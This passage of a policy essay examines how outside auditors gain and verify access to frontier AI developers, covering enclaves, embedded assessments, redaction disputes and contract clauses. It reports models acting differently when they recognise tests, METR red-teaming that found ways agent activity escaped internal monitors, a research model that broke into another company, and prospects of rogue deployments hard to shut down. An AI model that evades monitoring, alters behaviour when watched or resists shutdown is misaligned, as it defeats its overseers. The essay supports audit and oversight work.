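An auditor can also write a program that analyses activations and send it to the developer, which runs it and returns the results. *Structured access* described this option in 2022. Casper and colleagues discuss letting the auditor develop the program on a mock version of the model, so that it is likely to work the first time. The developer needs no permanent interface and can read the code before running it. But the auditor has to trust the developer to run the code unchanged, and a developer that reads the code learns what the auditor is looking for. Every correction also requires another review, so the method suits a fixed test better than an open-ended search.

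With a supervised terminal, the auditor works on the developer's computer while someone from the company watches. Casper and colleagues expect secure research environments like this to be more flexible and efficient than a remote interface. An auditor who sees something strange can follow it up at once. The computer should block changes automatically to keep the session read-only, since a supervisor may not understand every command.

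| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What the auditor must trust | What the developer must trust | Main cost | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection interface | Agreed activations or probe scores | The developer's servers and handling of the tests | The limits on data leaving | Building and running it | Tools exist; no common standard for audits |
| Secure enclave | Results that both sides approved | The chip, the cloud provider and the software | The same, plus the limits on data leaving | Code review, legal work and slower computing | Tested on a proprietary model for answers and a public model for activations |
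| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer and a proof | The mathematics, and that the committed model is the one in use | That the answer and the architecture reveal little | Heavy computation | Research |
| Auditor's code, run by the developer | The program's results | That the developer runs it unchanged and keeps the test private | Its own review of the code | Staff time for each version | Needs little new technology |
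| Supervised terminal | Whatever the session allows | The developer's computer | The auditor and the supervisor | Staff time and travel | Secure rooms are routine in other industries |

For most audits, an inspection interface is the sensible place to start. An enclave is worth the extra work if the tests would lose their value once the developer had seen them, as with a reserve set of prompts or classified questions about weapons.

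### What reading can't establish

Read-only access rules out fine-tuning, so the auditor can't use the method that worked best against models that hide their abilities. It also rules out steering and activation patching, so the auditor can't test whether information in the model affects its behavior.

An auditor who can read a model's activations, but not change them, could detect signs that the model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, in which probes and a tool that puts activations into words found such signs in 6.5% of cases. The model's outputs mentioned being tested in only 0.8%.

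Finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test requires an intervention. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, by editing its reasoning trace. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

### An isolated copy for experiments

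A developer can allow such experiments on a copy of the weights, so the auditor never touches the model that customers use. The developer loads the copy onto machines with no connection to the internet, its products or its training systems. The auditor can fine-tune, steer or patch the copy, and each experiment starts from the same saved version. Results go through the same checks as in a read-only audit before they leave. At the end, the developer deletes the copy and everything trained from it.

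Isolating the copy removes most of the risk of tampering, as long as nobody copies an altered version back into the company's systems. The copy also gives thieves a second target, so it needs the same protection as the original. To prevent misuse of a copy without safeguards, the developer can require two people to be present during tests and keep dangerous answers on the isolated machines.

Altering activations can also make leaks worse. An auditor who could set all but one entry of the last hidden vector to zero could read a column of the final weight matrix from the logits, up to a scaling factor. Runs with altered activations should therefore return only answers or a few scores, even if ordinary runs return more.

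The model itself may be dangerous too. An isolated copy would have let the Hugging Face investigators rerun the research model that OpenAI had deactivated, but that model had already broken into another company. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop immediately if a model tried to alter its own weights or surroundings. But the attestation they describe checks software as it loads, so catching later changes would also require continuous monitoring.

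Auditors can run some causal tests without a copy of the model that they can change freely. Apollo Research asks developers that have their own tools for suppressing a model's recognition of tests to offer outside evaluators the same function. The developer would prepare the intervention, and the auditor would run each task with it on and off. This is much easier to secure, but the auditor has to trust that the intervention suppresses what the developer claims and nothing else. One check is to apply it to tasks unrelated to testing or safety, such as arithmetic, and see whether the answers change.

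## Auditors working inside the developer's offices

Auditors need some evidence that logs don't contain, such as what engineers know about a monitor's weaknesses and how managers decide whether to act on an alarm. A developer can give auditors this evidence by letting them work on its premises. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk staff. They read internal documents, interview employees and test running systems.

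In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend having auditors work inside a developer's offices mainly for assessing risks from the developer's own use of its models. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for a remote auditor, but the auditor would have trouble checking that the copy was accurate. The copy would also soon be out of date, because developers keep changing their models, tools and permissions.

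Working on site doesn't guarantee wide access. An auditor in the developer's building may have an account that opens only a few files, while a remote auditor could in principle have the same access as a remote employee. Readers therefore need the list of the auditor's permissions to judge an embedded assessment.

### Two reviews of internal monitoring

Developers use programs called monitors to review what their internal AI agents do and flag suspicious behaviour. In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's monitors in the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee worked on site for three weeks and tried to defeat part of the monitoring system. The arrangement was a one-off, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned. METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a problem.

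METR and Redwood Research later did similar work at OpenAI. Two researchers had three weeks of deep access to test the monitoring OpenAI was using as of 21 July, and METR published the results in October in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. This exercise was separate from the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. At both companies, the researchers found several ways an agent's activity could escape monitoring.

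The Anthropic pilot is good evidence that access to internal systems helps. METR described some of the weaknesses as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and the company fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. But even a monitor that catches everything is little use unless someone reads its alerts in time to prevent damage, and Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account doesn't mention any test of how staff handled alarms.

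### Why employee-like access is wider than read-only access

METR couldn't have tested Anthropic's monitors with a read-only account, because a tester has to produce misbehaviour to see whether a monitor catches it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded auditors get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. These employees can usually query internal models, run experiments and change test environments. They also attend meetings and read colleagues' messages, so they learn things that aren't in formal records. Employee-like access is therefore usually wider than read-only access, because the auditor can change things and see material that the developer didn't select.

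An auditor who reads an internal chat channel may see personal information and business plans mixed in with safety discussions, and a test attack on a live monitor may set off false alarms or disrupt real work. The company can tag the auditor's traffic so that staff can filter out the resulting alerts. The tag should stay hidden from the monitor and the agent, or the auditor will learn only how they respond to labelled tests.

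"Employee-like" is also a loose standard, because employees' permissions vary widely. A company that shows its own risk staff very little could show outsiders equally little and still call their access "employee-like". The contract should name the team whose permissions the auditor will share and attach a list of those permissions. A sensible arrangement would give the auditor the same read access as that team, then list separately each change the auditor may make and state whether it may affect live systems or only an isolated copy.

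### Security on site

Remote access often means sending credentials over the internet, and an attacker who breaks into the auditor's network may be able to use them. When auditors work on site, the developer can keep its most sensitive material on machines it manages, in a locked, supervised room. Lawyers in US patent cases already inspect the other side's source code this way, on secured computers. They can't take copies away, and someone logs every inspection.

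On-site auditors may learn more secrets than remote ones. They may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product or see a system outside the audit's scope. Employees may also tell auditors about concerns they haven't raised with management. Such a disclosure may embarrass the company, but it could also be the most useful thing the auditors hear.

Charnock and colleagues suggest several controls:

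- The auditors work away from teams whose projects have nothing to do with the assessment.
- Their laptops belong to the company, open only the agreed systems and log what the auditors do. Security staff can quickly cut off access.
- Staff screen material before it leaves, as some research centres do with health data. Contracts set rules for keeping and deleting notes.
- Auditors pass background checks and agree to wait before taking a job with a competitor.

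Some of these controls conflict with the auditor's need for privacy. Auditors should keep their test plans and suspicions off company laptops, and can store them on a separate machine outside the secure area. Notes that quote confidential records are harder to store privately, because the developer won't want them to leave the site. A lawyer whom both sides trust could hold them.

### Costs and dependence on the host

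Hosting auditors takes time from engineers, security staff and lawyers. A standard contract and a single employee who coordinates the visit would reduce the burden. The relative burden is probably greater for the auditors, because few organisations are qualified for this work and people on site can't test other companies' models at the same time.

Embedded assessments also carry a legal risk. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company that voluntarily lets auditors investigate its failures could likewise create documents that a court later obtains, while a competitor that refuses audits avoids this risk. This is a good argument for requiring embedded assessments at all the leading developers, or at least for agreeing in advance how to respond to a court order.

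The auditor's dependence on the developer is harder to fix. The developer controls the building, the devices and the computing power, and it may decide which auditors can enter and whom they can meet. Employees who know an auditor is reading a channel may move their conversation elsewhere. An auditor can guard against some of this by comparing interviews with logs and watching whether employees follow the company's written procedures.

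Despite these drawbacks, embedding auditors seems worthwhile for questions about a company's internal monitoring, security or decisions, because the evidence is hard to get any other way. It is a poor use of scarce auditors when the question is only how a finished model answers prompts.

### Length, timing and escalation

METR's visit to Anthropic had a fixed length. A fixed length makes planning easier, but before the auditor has seen the systems, both sides have to guess how long the work will take. The auditor may also run out of time to follow a surprising lead. A flexible assessment instead continues until the auditor has met agreed criteria, such as finishing a set of tests. A maximum length can stop it from running too long.

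In a continuous assessment, auditors stay with the developer long term. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Charnock and colleagues think AI is developing fast enough to justify continuous assessments now, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Their argument is strongest for monitoring, where a small change to the software can make last month's result obsolete. But auditors may not have enough people to do this at several companies at once.

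If the auditors can't stay permanently and the developer chooses when they visit, it can invite them when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare, so the contract can also require a visit after a serious incident, a large increase in a model's abilities or a change to the monitors. The auditors will usually depend on the developer to report these events.

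Surprise visits, which food and nuclear inspectors use, give the best view of ordinary conditions. They are hard to arrange if each one begins with background checks and new laptops. A developer could vet a team of auditors and prepare their devices once a year, so that they can arrive at short notice.

The contract also needs a process for escalating problems that the developer doesn't fix. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a named senior employee accountable for the response and referring serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, they suggest telling a government agency if the company's own bodies fail to act. An auditor who has left the site may not discover a failed fix until the next visit, so the contract should also require the developer to report when it has fixed each problem.

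### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams. The company could remove sensitive information from the team's reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

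The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter that month set conditions for such programmes. These include full editorial control for evaluators and no payments that depend on the findings, as well as the safeguards on ownership, lawsuits and funding described earlier. The letter's supporters include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks.

OpenAI published its own priorities and principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before auditors publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker or an AI agent could exploit, provided the delay has a firm limit.

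Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored the findings when making decisions. It proposed that each assessment try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Specific claims are a better starting point than an open-ended inspection because both sides can work out what evidence each claim requires.

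### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
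| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | A handful of models with raw reasoning traces, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

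METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on another test of the company's monitors. Goodfire's project is the least like an audit, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz reasonably compares it to contract work.

The most detailed public terms are Transluce's. Its staff were due to start their six weeks in early December. OpenAI pays for computing and supplies the devices, but Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI must approve each person who works on site and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

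Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. This restriction is a particular problem for an assessment meant to look inside the company. The committee will get the unredacted report, but the public will learn only about released models.

Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive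 conversation. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, lets employees share confidential information.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

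Apollo Research's team can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. The team can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. So an employee's tip can start an investigation but usually can't be published as evidence. This rule protects the company from rumours, but an employee may be reluctant to speak if OpenAI will later be asked to confirm what they said.

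On these terms, OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce can probably still learn a lot about the quality of OpenAI's tests from the tests and their transcripts, without reading staff messages. The missing access matters more for Apollo Research, whose questions cover almost everything OpenAI does with its models.

### The dispute over Apollo Research's scope

Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months. If all six worked full time, that would come to about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's pilot at Anthropic. The project was to examine four claims that Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says every developer must be able to make with confidence. The claims are that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models never attempted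 it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

In December, Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the "full scope" of the assessment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, also quotes the reply from OpenAI's Mark Chen, who called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and expressed disappointment at an "attempt to influence decision making" while discussions continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo Research, arguing that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and wasn't enough to assess the four claims.

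Apollo Research knew that its access would be limited. Its November announcement mentioned "scoped rules of access", and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo Research now complains that OpenAI interpreted those terms more narrowly than it had expected.

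Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the contract and the messages that followed. OpenAI's announcement gives some support to each side. For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", which is hard to reconcile with access to part of one model's training. But OpenAI was describing only a first stage, and Chen was defending the "initial" access. If OpenAI meant to add more models later, Meinke's phrase "full scope" would be wrong. The description of Apollo Research's access didn't specify the number of models, who would select them or when the second stage would begin.

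METR's first assessment at OpenAI is also narrow, but the announcement plainly limits it to the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Readers know from the start that METR's findings will concern that run. Apollo Research's broader claims need much broader evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What access to one part of one model's training would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training didn't encourage subversion | Checkpoints, tasks and reward records from every stage | The other stages and other models |
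| Strong tests don't bring out subversion | The models in use and freedom to design tests | Behaviour that later training adds or changes |
| Models never attempted subversion in internal use | Complete records of internal use, or a sample from a complete index | All internal use |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Raw traces, the monitors themselves and planted examples | Monitoring outside training |

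If Meinke's description is accurate and the access doesn't grow, Apollo Research could assess at most part of the first claim properly.

### A scope clause that would have exposed the disagreement

Words such as "selected" and "relevant" let each side sign while imagining a different audit. A better clause links each claim to named models, records and dates. For example:

> The auditor will assess the four claims in Schedule 1 for Models A, B and C. For each model, the developer will provide every checkpoint saved from 1 June to 30 November, the tasks and reward records for every stage of training, all records of internal use during those months, and working access to the monitors. The auditor will choose samples from a complete index and may interview any employee who worked on these systems. Access to Model A begins on 1 December, and access to Models B and C begins by 15 January. If any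 item arrives late, the assessment period will be extended by the length of the delay, and the auditor may publicly identify the missing item. The developer may add access at any time by written notice, but removing access requires an amendment signed by both parties. If a removal leaves too little evidence for a claim, the auditor will withdraw that claim from the assessment and may announce the change immediately.

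The schedule should list each claim in full with its evidence, much as the table does. It should also specify what the auditor may change, because "working access to the monitors" could mean sending test cases through them or altering their settings. The published version can replace secret model names with code names, but it should include the number of models and the stages of training.

The clause makes it easy to add records to the list, since a developer might object that it can't predict which records will be useful or that a long list will slow the first pilot. If OpenAI was willing to open only one part of one model's training at first, it could have agreed to a smaller clause with one claim and a date for discussing the rest. Apollo Research could then have decided in November whether that audit was worth six people's time.

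## Checking the evidence and reporting what was withheld

Before relying on what a developer has shown, an auditor needs to check that the model and the records are the real ones. Answers alone won't settle this. In the falsified-response experiment by Goyal and colleagues, auditors who saw only a model's predictions did no better than chance. These are the main checks available:

| Check | What a match shows | What it leaves open | Use on large models |
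|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights, published before the audit | Nobody has changed the file since | Whether that file answered the auditor's questions | Easy at any size, but outsiders can't check a closed model's file |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded the agreed software and weights | Physical tampering; what other machines run | Enclave tests on a small proprietary Gemini model and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 |
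| Zero-knowledge proof | A reply came from the fingerprinted weights | Whether customers get the same model | A 400-billion-parameter open model |
| Re-running transcripts | The model could plausibly have written the text | Missing transcripts; false command results | Exact repeats on a 235-billion-parameter open model |
| Comparing documents with interviews | Staff and records agree | Shared mistakes and rehearsed answers | Doesn't depend on model size |
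| Repeating tests after release | The public model behaves like the audited one on those tests | Rare behaviour; models used only internally | Possible for any model on sale |

### Fingerprints, attestation and proofs

The developer fingerprints a model by running its weights through a hash function and publishing the resulting string before the auditor reveals any tests. Changing even one weight changes the string. Hashing a 140 GB file takes minutes.

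Anyone can recompute the fingerprint of a downloadable model, but only the developer has the file for a closed one. The developer could therefore publish one model's fingerprint and use a different model to answer the auditor. It could also publish several fingerprints and later point to whichever model passed. To prevent this, the contract should allow only one fingerprint for each named version. Compressed copies need their own fingerprints, because compression changes the fingerprint even when the model behaves almost identically.

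Attestation can connect the fingerprint to a running machine. The enclave's software computes the fingerprint of the weights as it loads them, and the chip signs the result. The auditor then compares the signed fingerprint with the published string. If the servers that customers use produced the same attestation, the auditor could also confirm that they get the audited model. These checks depend on the chip's signing key staying secret, and the TEE.fail attack showed that it may not.

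A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve proved the output of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens a second on one GPU. At that speed, proving 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each would take about seven and a half hours.

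This makes proofs much more practical for a sample of replies than they looked a few years ago. They still take far too much computation to use on everything a company's agents do. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. A model of the same size that used all its weights would presumably take more computation to prove. Anthropic stands to benefit from a method that could satisfy its own auditors, but the code is open source, so others can look for flaws in it.

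### Re-running transcripts

An auditor can check a saved transcript by giving the model the same input and comparing the outputs, but these often differ even when the transcript is genuine. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. A rounding difference can change one token, which can then change the rest of the answer. When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

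Few production systems work that way, so the auditor will usually do better to keep the transcript's text fixed and ask how probable the model finds each token. If $p_A(x_t)$ is the probability that the fingerprinted model gives token $x_t$, and $p_B(x_t)$ the probability under a model that the developer might have substituted, the evidence from $T$ tokens is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_A(x_t)}{p_B(x_t)}$$

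Small differences per token add up quickly. If the log ratio averages 0.02 per token, model A assigns each token about 2% more probability than model B does, on average. After 1,000 tokens, $L = 20$, and the text is nearly 500 million times more likely under A than under B. For this comparison, the auditor needs the original sampling settings and has to guess which model might have replaced A. The comparison could miss a substitute that differs only slightly from A.

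The auditor can check saved activations by running the model again on the same inputs and comparing the results, allowing for small rounding differences. A match is good evidence that the developer didn't invent the activations, if the developer can't also fake the second run. This check is safest in an enclave that has attested to the weights.

Re-running can't detect false results from an AI agent's commands, because it takes those results as given. It also can't reveal transcripts that the developer never supplied. Re-running requires a working copy of the model, which the Hugging Face investigators didn't have, so a contract should require the developer to keep every audited checkpoint until the report is published.

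### Interviews and later tests

Checks on the model can't show whether the company follows its own rules. Suppose a policy requires staff to review every serious alert within a day. The auditor can ask the policy's author how it works, separately ask the people on duty what happened with the last serious alert, and then request the record of that alert. Any contradiction is worth investigating, but agreement is weaker evidence because managers may have briefed everyone or staff may be repeating the policy.

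When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Claude models might sabotage the company's work, it followed up on arguments in the drafts by getting further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Written answers are easier to quote and to hold someone to, but auditors can ask about something unexpected more easily in conversation.

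After the release, the auditor can buy ordinary access and repeat some of its tests. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao and colleagues ran a similar check on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. They compared each service's answers with those from the weights Meta had released, and 11 of the 31 differed. For a closed model, the auditor would compare the new answers with its own earlier results.

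Chance variation limits what these tests can detect. If a model scores 70% on 500 questions before release, its score on 500 fresh questions of equal difficulty could be six percentage points higher or lower by chance. The tests would detect a large drop in refusals of dangerous requests, but not a change that affects one answer in a thousand.

Even a confirmed result goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends stating the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdrawing the conclusion automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For a test of safety filters, a sensible condition would be that the developer hasn't changed the weights, the system prompt or the filters.

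### Stating the access

In 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", a standard summary to accompany an evaluation. A card covers the auditor's identity, the scope, methods, resources and access, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. Most of the reports they examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access.

The access entry is the one that readers of an audit most need, and it is easy to fill in uselessly. These invented examples show the difference:

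| Item | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Systems seen | "The developer's latest model" | "Model A, checkpoint of 3 May, fingerprint attached. We did not see Model B, which staff use internally." |
| Time | "Several weeks" | "18 working days, on 3 of which the interface was down" |
| Requests refused | "Access was subject to some limits" | "We made 14 requests. The developer granted 12, narrowed 1 and refused 1, for transcripts of internal use, citing privacy." |
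| Redactions | "We removed confidential details" | "The developer removed six passages, two of them about how often its monitors failed." |
| Effect on conclusions | "The findings stand" | "Our conclusion about monitoring rests mainly on the removed passages. The others do not." |

Reporting the number of requests is useful even when the developer refused none, because an auditor who asked for very little will also have few refusals to report. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant any request unless they have a specific reason not to, and that they explain any refusal to the evaluator.

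METR has published several statements that come close to this standard. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, records that Anthropic shared an unredacted version on 3 March and discusses the redactions in the public version. For the 2025 review, METR had drafts of both versions. This is the best arrangement because the auditor can see exactly what the public version leaves out.

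After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this had affected the conclusions. A list like this is much better than Sato's assurance alone, because a reader who thinks the long extracts could matter at least knows what to ask about.

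### The Frontier Risk Report

The most ambitious disclosure procedure so far was the one METR used for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments. The procedure went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw reasoning traces. It also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its progress was.
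2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could ask METR to remove or anonymise the rest.
4. METR wrote a single public report, combining this material with its own tests, public documents and the results of an earlier exercise to test Anthropic's monitors.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft. This was a notice, not a request for approval. METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to comments.

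METR stated at the top of the report that it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions, except where noted. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole.

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. It also said that nobody should call that work an audit. Later agreements let companies approve certain reports before publication, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

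The redaction statement is limited, though, because METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the main claims, and the text doesn't mark where. Readers therefore learn that METR thought nothing crucial was missing, but they can't see how much was removed or compare companies.

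Anonymity also makes the findings less useful. METR found that agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust, meaning hard for the companies to shut down, but expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. This joint finding is little help to someone deciding which of the four companies to trust, since one company's monitoring could be much worse than the others'. The companies might not have taken part if METR had ranked them, so the compromise was probably worthwhile for the first report of its kind. Regular reports, however, should name the company wherever a safeguard is missing. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

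### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR drew on far more evidence for its next major report but showed readers much less of what mattered. The project examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny reports that it ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use.

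METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

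Readers know that Anthropic redacted information because METR had negotiated the right to disclose this and to say whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Readers who have only the published benchmark figures can't tell precisely how much growth in AI capabilities has sped up. Using Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, METR estimated that growth had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1, a slight speed-up, to 2.9, almost a tripling, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The figures also can't show how much of the speed-up AI caused, because benchmark scores measure how well models perform, not why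 they improved.

METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not have settled the matter. But this ambiguity makes the redactions more of a problem, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion, and nobody outside can now examine the evidence. METR's summary would have been a decent substitute if the evidence had pointed clearly one way.

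Redaction can also change the impression a company gives of its findings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

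METR had read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR told the public that the published wording was more reassuring than the evidence justified, which readers could not have learned from the redacted report alone.

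The two METR reports therefore deserve different kinds of trust. METR's access makes the November conclusion valuable as informed expert testimony, but readers can't check most of the reasons for it.

### The argument over publication

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cites two unnamed people who said that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

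According to the two sources in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said that those it has worked with before choose their methods, findings and what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

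Anthropic's exception for new firms is hard to defend. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a system, but the company can correct mistakes by commenting on the report. New firms also have the least bargaining power, and a right to approve their reports would let the company block conclusions it dislikes.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the details. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, which is a commercial reason to keep it private and also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. A precise account of how an agent can evade a monitor could help attackers until the company has fixed the problem. Future models might also learn from it if it ended up in their training data.

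Companies also reasonably fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, but controlling the published text does little to prevent this, because an evaluator who takes a job at a rival still remembers what the report left out. Reuters describes measures that fit this risk better, such as barring evaluators from working at two companies at once and having company employees observe them at work. Evaluators can also limit what their own staff know. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

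The main objection to letting developers redact freely is that outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. One of Reuters' sources said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. In the November assessment, for example, the redacted evidence concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is valuable to competitors and central to judging whether its models are dangerous. Anthropic may have redacted that evidence for the reason it gave, but a company with bad results could give the same reason. Both companies also have a financial motive to avoid alarming findings, because they may list on the stock market.

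Charnock and colleagues propose a narrow right to redact sensitive information, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether each redaction matters to the conclusions. The developer would then publish its own follow-up, setting out which recommendations it will adopt. This is a good basic rule, and a contract can make it more precise:

- If an exact figure would help rivals, the auditor publishes a range.
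- If a weakness is still open, the auditor publishes its existence and severity at once, and the details after the fix or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. The contract can allow one extension for a flaw that is unusually dangerous.
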